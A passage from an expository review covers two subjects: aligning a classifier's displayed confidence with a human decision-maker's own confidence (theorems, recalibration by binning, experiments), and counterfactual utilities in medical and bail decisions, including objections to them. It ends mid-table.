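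The size of a reversal also doesn't determine how much harm it does. A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 does no harm if c is 1/2, because testing is right in both cells, and even a reversal that crosses the threshold does little harm if it affects few patients. In the card game, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated how often players would have been right with the best monotone use of both confidences. This rate was barely lower in groups with larger reversals. The accuracy of the players' actual final guesses differed more between groups, so most of that difference must have come from how players used the two confidences, rather than from the limit imposed by monotonicity.

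## Aligning the classifier's confidence with the human's: methods and experiments

A doctor with good records could learn the exceptions in a table like the six-cell one and break monotonicity wherever that improves her decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez instead propose changing the confidence the classifier displays, so that a doctor who takes both that confidence and her own at face value can still decide well. This requires the displayed confidence to fit her own, a property they call human-alignment.

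### Alignment and its tolerance

A classifier is perfectly aligned with the doctor if the disease rate never falls when both confidences stay the same or rise:

P(Y = 1 | H = h, B = b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | H = h′, B = b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

Real classifiers will at best come close to perfect alignment, so the full definition includes a tolerance, α. In an α-aligned classifier, the disease rate can fall by at most α when neither the human's confidence nor the classifier's decreases. One may first exclude up to a fraction α/2 of the feature combinations at each level of H, so that a few unusual cases don't decide the result.

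In the previous section's six-cell table, the largest such fall is 0.4, so α is 0.4. Setting combinations aside doesn't lower α, because at most 20% can be set aside at each level, and each of the three sets of laboratory results at h3 makes up a third of the combinations there.

Only the order of the displayed numbers matters for alignment. Squaring every number would turn 0.8 into 0.64 and 0.5 into 0.25, which would ruin calibration but leave alignment unchanged. A display can also be both calibrated and aligned without being informative. A classifier that displays 0.4 for every patient in the six-cell table is calibrated, because 40% of them have the disease, and perfectly aligned, because the disease rate rises with H. But the doctor learns nothing from it and is right in 60% of cases, as she would be alone.

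### What Theorem 5 guarantees

According to Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's Theorem 5, if a classifier is α-aligned, there is a monotone policy whose expected utility falls short of the best policy's by at most

α × [u(1,1) − u(0,1) + 1.5 × (u(0,0) − u(1,0))].

The two differences are again the costs of a missed case and of a needless test.

To see why alignment limits the loss, suppose a doctor tests at a pair of confidences if the disease rate reaches her threshold c there, or at any other pair where neither confidence is higher. Her policy is monotone, and she tests everybody worth testing. She also tests some patients she shouldn't, but if no combinations are set aside, α-alignment keeps the disease rate among them at c − α or above. Testing where the rate is p, below c, loses (c − p) times the sum of the two costs, so she loses at most α times that sum per patient. The theorem's bound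 is somewhat larger and also covers the combinations set aside.

If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the bracket equals 2.5, and the bound for the six-cell table is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0. Utility ranges from 0 to 1, so this bound excludes no possible loss. The actual loss is 0.067, the difference between 70% and 63.3% right decisions. The bound is much larger because it covers the case where a reversal of the maximum size affects every patient. In the table, the best monotone policy is suboptimal at only two of the six pairs and loses 0.2 at each, which averages 0.4/6 = 0.067.

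With these utilities, the theorem's bound is informative only if α is below 0.2. Testing everybody and testing nobody are both monotone policies, and one of them is right at least half the time, so a monotone doctor who chooses well never loses more than 0.5, whatever α is. To guarantee a loss of at most five percentage points, α must be 0.02 or less. The smallest reversal in the previous section's table of real data was 0.06, which gives a bound of 15 percentage points.

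The theorem is more useful for showing what happens as α shrinks. The bound shrinks in proportion and reaches zero under perfect alignment, so some monotone policy is then as good as any policy based on the two confidences. A better way to find out how much worse monotone policies do in a particular clinic is to calculate the best policy and the best monotone policy directly from the clinic's own table. Both the theorem and this calculation show only how good a monotone policy can be, so a monotone doctor may still set her cut-offs in the wrong places.

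### Calibrating at each level of the doctor's confidence

One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which means calibration within each of several groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it as a fairness requirement, because a classifier can be calibrated for a whole population and still be badly wrong about part of it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez use the doctor's confidence levels as the groups.

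Suppose the classifier is calibrated at every level of H. Then when the screen displays 0.3, 30% of the patients have the disease, whether the doctor's confidence was low, medium or high. The disease rate at any pair of confidences equals the displayed number, so it cannot fall when that number rises. If the rates may differ from the displayed numbers by up to α/2, one rate could be α/2 above its displayed number and another α/2 below, so the largest possible fall is α. Their Theorem 8 uses this idea to derive α-alignment from multicalibration with a tolerance of α/2.

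An existing classifier can get this property through an algorithm called uniform mass binning, which adjusts its numbers without retraining it:

1. Collect cases with known labels in which the doctor stated her confidence before seeing the classifier's.
2. Divide the cases by her confidence, H.
3. At each level of H, sort the cases by the classifier's original confidence and cut the list into bins of equal size.
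4. In each bin, calculate the share of cases with Y = 1.
5. For a new patient, ask for H first. Then find the bin at that level which contains the classifier's original confidence, and display the share calculated for that bin.

The procedure can be this simple because every case belongs to exactly one level of H. If the groups overlapped, as women and smokers do, correcting the numbers for one group could disturb them for another.

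With enough data and one bin for each original number, the algorithm turns the six-cell table into the following display.

| | Originally 1/3 | Originally 0.4 | Originally 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 (low) | 0.2 | – | – |
| h2 (medium) | 0.2 | 0.6 | – |
| h3 (high) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A doctor who tests whenever the new display is at least 0.5 is right in 70% of cases, the same as under the best possible policy. She no longer has to know about the reversals because the algorithm accounts for them. For a patient at h3, the algorithm raises an original confidence of 1/3 to 0.6 and lowers one of 0.4 to 0.2.

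Wide bins reduce this gain. If the first two columns shared a bin at h3, the screen would display their average, 0.4, for both. The doctor would then test only at (h2, b2) and (h3, b3) and would be right in 66.7% of cases.

The new display already takes the doctor's confidence into account, so weighing that confidence again would count it twice. Her best policy is to compare the displayed number with c, which a computer could do just as well. She then contributes only the confidence she stated at the start.

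Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that binning achieves the tolerance α, with probability at least 1 − ξ, if the number of cases is of the order of

|H| / (α²λγ) × log(|H| / (λξ)).

|H| is the number of levels of the doctor's confidence, 1/λ is the number of bins at each level, and γ is a share of patients that every level must reach. Halving α takes four times as many cases. A rarely used level is also expensive, because the bins at that level fill slowly.

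The formula omits a constant factor, but a rough calculation indicates how many cases are needed. A rate near one half, estimated from n cases, has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Reducing two standard errors to 0.05 takes 400 cases per bin, or 8,000 cases for four levels with five bins each. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suspect that an algorithm designed specifically for alignment could work with fewer cases, because multicalibration is a stronger condition than alignment requires.

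### A comparison across four tasks

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for an effect of alignment in data that Vodrahalli and colleagues had collected. The full dataset contains 34,783 predictions by 1,088 people. To make the tasks comparable, they kept only participants from the United States who were told the AI was 80% accurate, which left 15,063 predictions by 471 people. The four tasks (cities, paintings, sarcasm and census incomes) are those in the previous section's table of reversals, and each had about 32 items.

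The reanalysis measured misalignment in two ways. The maximum alignment error is the previous section's largest reversal, here calculated with fewer confidence levels. The expected alignment error averages the fall in the rate over all pairs of cells in which neither confidence goes down, counting a pair as zero if there is no fall. The table also gives the expected calibration error, an average gap between the displayed confidence and the actual rate. The last three columns show the AUC, which measures how well the confidences rank the cases.

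| Task | Maximum alignment error | Expected alignment error | Calibration error | AUC, AI alone | AUC, human alone | AUC, human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.013 | 0.00006 | 0.066 | 0.844 | 0.790 | 0.847 |
| Art | 0.058 | 0.00045 | 0.084 | 0.867 | 0.727 | 0.820 |
| Sarcasm | 0.224 | 0.0038 | 0.085 | 0.899 | 0.825 | 0.865 |
| Census | 0.298 | 0.0090 | 0.109 | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.799 |

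People assisted by the AI did better than the AI alone only in the cities task, where the AI's confidence was also best aligned with theirs. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez take this as support for their theorems.

The support is weak. The advantage in the cities task is 0.003, and the other three tasks don't follow the expected order. In the census task, which has the worst alignment, people with AI came within 0.001 of the AI alone. In the art task, with much better alignment, they fell short by 0.047, perhaps because they were so much worse than the AI at judging paintings. Calibration error also rises from the top of the table to the bottom, so even a clear pattern could have been due to calibration.

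Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge the main limitation. Their analysis compares different tasks, so it cannot show that people doing the same task would decide better with a better-aligned classifier. They advise treating their conclusions with caution until someone tests this in an experiment.

### A card game with adjustable alignment

Two years later they ran an experiment with 703 people recruited online. In each of 24 rounds, the game shows the player 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards and draws one card at random from the whole pile. The player says how confident they are that the drawn card is red and guesses its colour, then sees the AI's confidence and can revise both answers. A correct final guess earns a point worth 12 pence, and a wrong one loses a point.

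Each number the AI displays is used for two piles, one with more red cards than the number implies and one with fewer by the same amount. Each player gets both piles once, so the AI is calibrated by design.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez varied the alignment by changing which 21 cards players saw. In one group, the game biased the cards towards the AI's number. When the pile was redder than that number, each black card was four times as likely as each red card to be shown next, and when the pile was less red, these odds were reversed.

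Suppose the AI displays 46% for both piles, the first with 40 red cards (62%) and the second with 20 (31%). Without bias, players would usually see more red from the first pile. With bias, the chance that the first card they see is red is 10/35 (29%) for the first pile and 80/125 (64%) for the second. Players therefore tend to be more confident of red when red is less likely, which is the kind of reversal that alignment rules out.

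A second group saw cards biased away from the AI's number, and a third saw unbiased cards. A fourth group saw cards biased towards the AI's number, but the screen displayed recalibrated confidences. The researchers recalibrated these by binning, with four levels of player confidence and five bins per level, using games by 302 separately recruited participants. They excluded 42 of these participants for unusual answers to simple test rounds. Each of the four main groups had about 100 players before similar exclusions.

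Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured the following errors.

| Cards shown | Maximum alignment error | Expected alignment error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without bias | 0.06 | 0.0003 | 0.055 |
| Biased away from the AI's number | 0.10 | 0.00065 | 0.090 |
| Biased towards the AI's number | 0.20 | 0.00693 | 0.036 |
| Biased towards the AI's number, display recalibrated | 0.12 | 0.00236 | 0.033 |

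Among the three groups with the original display, the worst-aligned group had the lowest calibration error. The experiment therefore separates alignment from calibration, which the four tasks did not do.

A guess counted as right if it matched the majority colour of the whole pile. When players' first guess was wrong, their final guess was right more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned one, by at least 15 percentage points. Under the statistical model, the odds that this difference was real were more than 100 to 1. When the first guess was right, the better-aligned groups did slightly worse, by one and two percentage points, because the AI's advice led some players to abandon a right answer.

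The groups also saw different cards, so the 15 points are not purely an effect of alignment. Suppose a pile is 55% red, but the bias makes a player see mostly black. In the group with bias away from the AI's number, the bias favors black only if the AI displays more than 55%, so the number counters the player's mistake. In the group with bias towards the AI's number, the bias favors black only if the AI displays less than 55%. It may display 45%, which confirms the player's mistake. A player who starts wrong therefore has a less helpful AI in the worst-aligned group, whatever policy the player follows. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez report that the AI and the player's first guess disagreed over a wider range of games in the better-aligned groups.

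Comparing the original and recalibrated displays avoids this problem, because both groups saw the same kinds of pile with the same bias. Recalibration raised the share of correct final guesses by an estimated two percentage points, both for players whose first guess was wrong and for those whose first guess was right. The evidence for an improvement was strong for players who started right, with odds above 100 to 1, but weak for those who started wrong, at 2.59 to 1.

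The gain might have been larger if recalibration had removed more of the misalignment. It cut the maximum error from 0.20 to 0.12, still twice the error in the group without bias, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect better results from finer bins or more data. However, their algorithm calculated the rate in each bin from the known share of red cards in every pile. A hospital would have only a yes-or-no outcome for each patient, so it would need more cases to reach the same precision.

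### Confidence that separates right advice from wrong

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when an AI's confidence is misleading. They asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone. They then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on exactly half of the puzzles.

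The researchers called the AI's confidence calibrated if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, and miscalibrated if it was high on a wrong answer or low on a right one. It was calibrated on eight puzzles and miscalibrated on seven. On the remaining five, the AI had medium confidence.

| | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after advice | +20 points | +2 points |
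| 95% confidence interval | 18 to 23 | 0 to 4 |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Automation bias compares how often people abandon a right answer after wrong advice with how often they keep it. Conservatism bias compares how often people keep a wrong answer after right advice with how often they correct it. Conservatism bias increased much more than automation bias, so the most common problem was that people ignored right advice labelled as low-confidence.

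Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" in an unusual sense. When a classifier that is calibrated in the usual sense displays 80%, it is wrong in one case out of five, and they would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. They varied whether the label separated right answers from wrong ones. A classifier can be calibrated in the usual sense and still separate them poorly. One that is right half the time and always displays 50% doesn't separate them at all. All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle appeared in only one condition, so some of the difference between conditions may come from the puzzles.

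One assumption behind alignment is that people follow the AI more readily when its confidence is higher. The study supports this assumption, though it did not measure alignment. Participants did so even on the puzzles where this misled them.

Fregosi and colleagues contrast their result with a finding by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou that people sometimes decide better when an AI overstates its confidence. The two results are compatible. Overstating every confidence value by a fixed rule can keep the displayed values in the same order, which preserves their alignment. In the puzzle experiment, however, the labels ranked some right answers below wrong ones, and no fixed rule for reading the labels could correct that order.

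### Learning a cut-off from feedback

So far, alignment has mattered because it lets a monotone doctor do well. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that it can also make the best policy easier to learn. Without alignment, as the previous section reported, there are cases in which any learner's regret over N patients is at least of the order of √(|H||B|N), where |B| is the number of values the screen can display. Under perfect alignment, a simple algorithm keeps the regret to at most the order of

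√(|H| N log N).

The formula no longer depends on the number of displayed values. Without alignment, the disease rate at one displayed value implies nothing about the rate at the next, so the doctor has to learn whether to test at each pair of confidences separately. With four levels of H and ten displayed values, there are 40 pairs. Under perfect alignment, the disease rate at a given level of H never falls as the displayed value rises. The best policy is therefore to test above some cut-off b*(h), and the doctor has to learn only four cut-offs, one for each level of H.

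One patient also provides evidence about every cut-off at her level of H. Suppose the screen displays 0.7 and the patient turns out to be ill. Every cut-off below 0.7 would have led to the right decision, and every other cut-off to the wrong one. The algorithm scores each cut-off on all earlier patients at the same level of H and uses the one with the best score.

Comparing more options normally increases the risk that one of them looks good by luck. Cut-offs are an exception because of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. The chance that the share of n observations at or below a value differs from the true probability by more than ε, at even one value, is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With 1,000 patients and ε = 0.05, this bound is about 1.3%, whether the screen can display ten different values or a million. The algorithm needs only shares of this kind to score its cut-offs.

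The benefit of alignment depends on how many confidence values the screen can display. Ignoring constants, the general lower limit exceeds the limit under alignment by a factor of √(|B| / log N), where |B| is the number of displayed values. For 3,000 patients, log N is about 8, so the factor is 3.5 with 100 displayed values and 1.1 with ten. Corvelo Benz and colleagues improve the limit to the order of √(N log N) when the number of human confidence levels is small enough relative to N.

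They tested the algorithm on the data from the card game and the four tasks, divided into four levels of human confidence and at most 13 displayed values. In each of 100 runs, they shuffled the recorded cases and had the algorithm decide them one by one, revealing each label after the decision. They did the same with two standard methods that also assume a rising rate, and with a baseline that learned every pair of confidences separately.

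None of the eight datasets was perfectly aligned. In seven, the algorithm and both standard methods still learned the best policy, with lower regret than the baseline. The exception was the census task, where the maximum alignment error was 0.67 with these finer divisions. The methods only require the rate to rise with the AI's confidence at each level of human confidence, which was roughly true in the other seven datasets. But all the learners were computer programs replaying old cases, and no experiment has yet tested whether people learn faster from an aligned classifier.

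If alignment fails, the algorithm still approaches the best policy that uses one cut-off per level. The bound in Theorem 5 also applies to the loss compared with the best policy overall. In the six-cell table, the best policy with one cut-off per level tests at b2 or above when the doctor's confidence is h2, and only at b3 when it is h3. This policy is right in 66.7% of cases, compared with 63.3% for the best monotone policy, because its cut-off can rise with the doctor's own confidence.

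### Requirements in practice

A recalibrated display requires the doctor to enter her confidence first for every patient, and the bins no longer fit if she later changes how she uses the confidence scale. Theorem 5 also covers classifiers that use only X, so a hospital could instead ask doctors for their confidence only during a trial period, then choose an existing classifier that is accurate and proved well aligned with them. Noise in the stated confidences would affect this choice as well as any recalibration.

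The theory also covers only two labels and two decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez think it could extend to choices among several treatments, but someone would first have to work out which conditions the utility function should meet. They expect sequences of linked decisions to be considerably harder. The theory deals only with maximizing average utility, while a hospital may also care about fairness between patients.

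The learning result requires observing the label after every decision, whatever the decision. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give the example of doctors who decide whether to start antibiotics before a laboratory culture is ready and learn the result either way. The early test does not meet this requirement if only the test can reveal the disease. A doctor whose cut-off is too low will notice that many of the patients she tests are healthy, but if it is too high, she won't find out which untested patients were ill and will have no reason to lower it. Binning has the same problem because it needs the disease rate in every bin, including those where doctors rarely test. A hospital could fill the gap by testing a random sample of patients regardless of the doctor's or the classifier's confidence, though some of those tests would be unnecessary.

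## Utility: scoring what happened and what would have happened

The thresholds and guarantees described so far all use u(T,Y), the value of a decision given the patient's label. When Y is whether the patient has the disease today, this utility can penalise unnecessary tests, because a patient who turns out healthy was already healthy before the test. This approach fails when the decision changes the outcome. Suppose Y is advanced disease in five years, and a doctor tests two patients who both stay well. The first stayed well only because the test led to early treatment, while the second would have stayed well without it. T = 1 and Y = 0 for both patients, so u(T,Y) scores the two tests the same.

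Bail decisions have the same problem. A judge may believe that detaining someone who would not have reoffended is worse than failing to prevent an offence. But if the judge detains someone who then commits no offence, u(T,Y) is the same whether or not that person would have offended if released. A counterfactual utility, u(T; Y(0), Y(1)), can distinguish the two cases because it depends on the outcome under each possible decision.

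### Four types of defendant

In *Triage Score*, Imai and colleagues write T = 1 for cash bail, T = 0 for release, and Y = 1 for a rearrest. The two potential outcomes divide defendants into four types.

| Type | Rearrest after release, Y(0) | Rearrest after cash bail, Y(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

Four types and two decisions give eight utilities to choose. For example, cash bail can score lower for a safe defendant than for a preventable one, although neither commits another offence when bail is imposed. If decisions never changed outcomes, every defendant would be safe or hopeless. Y alone would then reveal the type, so u(T,Y) would be enough.

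The average utility of a policy depends on how common each type is. As with the rescued and spoiled cases earlier, even a perfect randomised trial is usually not enough to determine these proportions.

To see which utilities this affects, take a group of defendants and replace one safe and one hopeless person with one preventable and one backlash person. If the judge releases both members of either pair, exactly one reoffends. If the judge gives both of them cash bail, again exactly one reoffends. The exchange therefore changes nothing that a trial could measure. But it may change how strongly a utility favours bail. Let g be the gain in utility from choosing bail rather than release for a given type. The exchange leaves the total gain unchanged only if

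g(safe) + g(hopeless) = g(preventable) + g(backlash).

*Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) uses this condition, which Ang Li and Judea Pearl called "gain equality". The medical principle "first, do no harm" violates it, at least as Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang translate it into a utility. They count causing a death by treatment as worse than failing to prevent one. For the early test, preventing a case of advanced disease might be worth 1, and causing one through complications of treatment might be worth −2. If the test itself is free, the gains are 0 for safe and hopeless patients, 1 for preventable ones and −2 for backlash ones. The left side of the condition is then 0 and the right side is −1, so the value of testing depends on something no trial can measure.

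### Additive utilities

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove a general version of this result for any number of decisions and outcomes. They call a utility additive if it is a sum of terms, each of which depends on the decision and only one potential outcome. There may also be an extra term that depends on all the potential outcomes together but not on the decision. (They work with losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed.)

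If the recorded features include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and every decision had some chance of occurring in every group, the difference in expected utility between any two policies is identifiable exactly when the utility is additive. Under the same assumptions, the expected utility of a single policy is identifiable exactly when the utility can be written without the extra term.

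Additivity is sufficient because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Each average involves only one potential outcome, and a trial shows how that outcome is distributed. Additivity is also necessary, because otherwise some exchange like the one above would change the utility without changing the data.

With two decisions, an additive utility can be written as

U(1) = a₁(Y(1)) + r₀(Y(0))

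U(0) = a₀(Y(0)) + r₁(Y(1)).

Here a₁ and a₀ are the values of the outcome that occurs, while r₁ and r₀ are the values attached to the outcome of the decision not taken. Now subtract r₀(Y(0)) + r₁(Y(1)) from both lines. This amount is the same for both decisions, so subtracting it doesn't affect which is better. What remains is

a₁(Y(1)) − r₁(Y(1)) for T = 1

a₀(Y(0)) − r₀(Y(0)) for T = 0.

Each line now depends only on the outcome that occurs, so the standard utility u(t,y) = a_t(y) − r_t(y) ranks all policies exactly as the counterfactual utility does.

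For example, suppose advanced disease lowers utility by 1, the early test lowers it by 0.1, and testing someone who would have stayed well without the test lowers it by another 0.2. The equivalent standard utility omits the 0.2 penalty and instead adds 0.2 when an untested patient stays well.

| Patient | Counterfactual: test / no test | Standard: test / no test | Gain from testing, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
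| Safe | −0.3 / 0 | −0.1 / 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Preventable | −0.1 / −1 | −0.1 / −1 | 0.9 |
| Backlash | −1.3 / 0 | −1.1 / 0.2 | −1.3 |
| Hopeless | −1.1 / −1 | −1.1 / −1 | −0.1 |

A doctor can therefore discourage needless tests with a standard utility u(T,Y), even though its value doesn't show which tests were needless. With two possible decisions, either a counterfactual utility ranks policies the same way as some standard utility, or the differences in utility between policies usually cannot be determined from data.

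One solution is to assume that no patient is the backlash type. The exchange is then impossible, and we can learn from a trial how common the other types are. The share of hopeless patients is the rate of advanced disease with testing, and the share of preventable ones is the amount by which testing lowers that rate. Koch and Imai prove that every counterfactual utility is additive when the outcome is binary and the decisions can be put in a single order so that none is worse for anyone than the one before it. As with other assumptions about individuals, a trial can refute this one but never prove it.

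### Three decisions

Additive utilities have a new use when there are three or more possible decisions, which Koch and Imai illustrate with a judge who can release an arrested person, release them under supervision, or detain them. Their utility penalises the judge for a harsh decision when a more lenient one would also have led to no crime.

Suppose a crime subtracts 1 from utility, and 40% of a group would commit one if released without supervision. Detention prevents all crime but subtracts 0.25, plus another 0.2 if the person would have committed no crime under supervision. There are no other penalties. Release without supervision then scores −0.4 on average. If 60% of the group would commit no crime under supervision, detention scores −0.25 − 0.12 = −0.37, which is better than release. If 90% would commit none, detention scores −0.25 − 0.18 = −0.43, which is worse.

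The ranking of release and detention thus depends on what would have happened under supervision. A standard utility cannot capture this dependence, because it compares release and detention using only the outcomes of those two decisions. The expected counterfactual utility is still identifiable, because data on supervised defendants show how many stay out of trouble. Koch and Imai say that such a utility measures the difficulty of a decision as well as its accuracy, since it gives more credit for a good outcome when few of the alternatives would have achieved it.

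This works only if the penalty attached to an alternative depends on which decision the judge took. In the example, the penalty applies to detention but not to release. If every other decision carried the same penalty, one could subtract it as before and be left with a standard utility.

### Triage scores and the Utah trial

A risk score predicts only Y(0), whereas a triage score, as Imai and colleagues define it, gives the probability of each of the four types. Risk scores correspond to the special case where the utility depends on the type only through Y(0). For a given decision, safe and backlash defendants then have the same utility, and so do preventable and hopeless ones.

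Imai and colleagues also define triage scores for more than two decisions, using an additive formula. It gives the outcome of an alternative the same value whichever other decision the judge took, so the subtraction above works for any number of decisions. Though they present this as a case where standard utilities fall short, their formula always ranks policies as some standard utility would. Koch and Imai's more general formula avoids this.

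Imai and colleagues applied their method to a trial in four Utah counties with 9,855 cases, counting only each defendant's first arrest in the study period. The trial randomized, by defendant, whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation. Judges released 18.3% of defendants without requiring cash bail when they didn't have the assessment and 23.6% when they did. Judges were still much harsher than the assessment's recommendations. In 52.7% of the cases decided without it, the judge imposed cash bail although the assessment would have recommended release.

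The study assumes that the researchers saw everything the judge saw, so no private features V remain hidden. This is more plausible than usual because the researchers had the judges' files. But the most informative document was often a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, a paragraph or two of free text. The researchers used a language model to convert this text into numbers, so the analysis also assumes that the conversion preserved whatever swayed the judge.

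The assumption is needed to evaluate rules that no judge followed, such as always accepting the recommendation. It isn't needed to compare judges with and without the assessment. With two possible decisions, every additive utility is equivalent to a standard one, so one can average u(T,Y) in each arm of the trial.

Imai and colleagues then varied the utility. A rearrest after release costs 1, cash bail costs k, and a rearrest after bail costs m, which is between 0 and 1. There is a regret of r if the judge imposed bail when release would have led to no rearrest, and a regret of r × m if the judge released someone when bail would have led to none. If p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of rearrest after release and after bail, bail has the higher expected utility when

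(1 + r)(p₀ − m·p₁) > k + r(1 − m).

Setting m = 0 gives the risk-score case, where the rule is to impose bail if p₀ > (k + r)/(1 + r). The right-hand side is the threshold c of the earlier decision rule, with regret included in the loss from needless bail. Setting m = 1 gives a rule based on the effect of bail, which is to impose bail if p₀ − p₁ > k/(1 + r).

| Cost of bail k = 0.2 | No regret (r = 0) | Regret r = 0.5 |
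|---|---|---|
| Risk score (m = 0): impose bail if the risk of rearrest exceeds | 20% | 47% |
| Triage score (m = 1): impose bail if it lowers the risk by more than | 20 points | 13 points |

Regret makes the first rule more lenient and the second harsher. When m = 1, the judge also regrets releasing people whom bail would have stopped, and that regret outweighs the regret about needless bail.

In the trial, decisions made with the assessment were more lenient, so they compared better when bail carried a larger penalty. Adding a small amount of regret tended to widen the range of utilities under which they were clearly better than decisions made without the assessment, but this effect weakened as regret increased. Under some utilities, neither set of decisions was clearly better.

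Imai and colleagues also looked for the best decision tree with at most two levels of questions. For missed court dates, with r = 0.1, the best tree recommended much less cash bail as m rose from 0. At m = 0, a missed date after bail carries no penalty, so the utility counts bail as removing the whole risk even if it changes nobody's behaviour. The researchers chose all these utilities for illustration, and a court using the method would first have to choose its own utilities.

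### Russian roulette

All of this assumes that it makes sense to score a decision partly by what would have happened otherwise. In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) argue that such a utility can recommend something absurd. In their example, someone has to fire one of two guns at themselves, each with one bullet and a freshly spun cylinder. The first gun has six chambers and the second has seven, so anyone would choose the second, where the chance of death is 1/7 instead of 1/6.

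Now treat the first gun as the status quo and apply "first, do no harm". A life saved by switching counts as 0.5, and a life lost by switching counts as −1. The two spins are independent, which gives these probabilities:

| What would happen | Probability | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Survive with either gun | 5/6 × 6/7 = 30/42 | 0 |
| Die with the first, survive with the second | 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 | +0.5 |
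| Survive with the first, die with the second | 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 | −1 |
| Die with either gun | 1/6 × 1/7 = 1/42 | 0 |

The expected value of switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −2/42 = −1/21. The utility recommends the more dangerous gun.

Because the utility isn't additive, the answer depends on the joint distribution. If h is the probability of the third row, the second row has probability h + 1/42, and the expected value of switching is 1/84 − h/2. The two death rates are compatible with any h from 0 to 1/7. If the outcomes with the two guns are independent, h is 5/42. If everyone who would survive with the first gun would also survive with the second, h is 0 and switching is worth +1/84.

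Gelman and Mikhaeil propose keeping asymmetric utilities but treating the result of each spin as chance rather than as a fixed fact about the player. They first calculate the probability of survival with each gun, then apply the asymmetric weights to the difference. Switching raises this probability, so its value is 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84.

Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast this with two antidotes for an otherwise fatal snakebite. The existing one fails in the one-sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and the new one fails in the one-seventh who have a different, independent condition. The numbers are the same as for the guns, but a patient's genes now determine which antidotes would work. They therefore keep the original calculation, and the asymmetric utility favours the existing antidote.

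The distinction isn't purely physical. In another of Gelman and Mikhaeil's examples, a company must lose either the customers whose Social Security numbers are divisible by 6 or those whose numbers are divisible by 7. Each customer's fate is fixed in advance, but nothing relevant distinguishes the two groups, so they think it could make sense to treat the losses as chance. They think the right model depends on why one wanted an asymmetric utility.

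In an SCM, once the noise is fixed, a player has a definite outcome with each gun. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) generalises Pearl's account of counterfactuals by dropping the assumption of determinism, but it still treats the outcomes of the two guns as independent here. Allowing for chance is therefore not enough to avoid the −1/21. One must also average over the chance before applying the utility, as Gelman and Mikhaeil do.

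### Objections to counterfactual utility

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, reject the whole approach as "dangerously misguided". Their main ethical argument is that choosing the treatment with the higher recovery rate, given what the doctor knows about the patient, maximises recoveries, so any method that sometimes chooses differently must lead to fewer.

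They illustrate this with invented data from Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl. In a trial, 49% of both men and women recover with treatment, and 21% recover without it. Mueller and Pearl combine these results with records of patients who chose their own treatment, which in this unusual case gives the exact share of each type. Treatment benefits 28% of women and harms none, while it benefits 49% of men and harms 21%. If harm counts three times as much as benefit, men should go untreated, because 3 × 21 is more than 49, even though only 21% of them would then recover instead of 49%.

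Letting men choose for themselves is better than either of these policies. In the same records, 70% of the men who did so recovered. The men who wanted treatment would never have recovered without it, and those who didn't want it would never have recovered with it. Dawid and Senn agree that a doctor who knows a patient's preference should use it. The superoptimal rule described earlier does this, and it requires no counterfactual utility.

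Dawid and Senn also make three other objections:

- Potential outcomes have no real existence unless the laws of physics already determine what would happen under each treatment, and even then doctors lack the information to use them.
- Combining trials with ordinary records requires that both contain similar patients with similar treatment preferences. They cite a trial of arthritis drugs whose two parts had nearly identical designs, yet patients on the same drug had different results in each.
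- Even if the probabilities of benefit and harm were known, it is unclear how they should guide a decision.

Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither approach, but they raise several problems for the counterfactual one. Like Dawid and Senn, they point out that when the outcome is death, maximising a counterfactual utility generally means that more people die. They also question whether counterfactual harm is what doctors mean by harm. Suppose two drugs perform equally well in trials, but some patients would survive only with the first and others only with the second. Whichever drug a doctor prescribes, some patients would have done better with the other, yet either choice follows accepted standards of care. Sarvet and Stensrud propose instead that a treatment is harmful if its expected outcome is worse, given what the doctor can know about the patient.

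Their other concern is accountability. Except in extreme circumstances, patients never learn their type, so nobody can check afterwards what utility a decision achieved. Using such utilities in public policy, they write, "coerces conformity to an unverifiable metaphysics". If the data only bound the expected utility, analysts also need a rule for choosing within the bounds. They might maximise the worst possible result or minimise the largest possible regret, and these rules can lead to different treatment choices even with unlimited data.

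A third objection is that counterfactual utilities can produce circular preferences. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, report an example of this by Sawant and Stensrud (2026). Three treatments lead to health outcomes on a scale from 1 (worst) to 6 (best):

| Treatment | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| A | 1 with probability 1/6, 4 with probability 5/6 |
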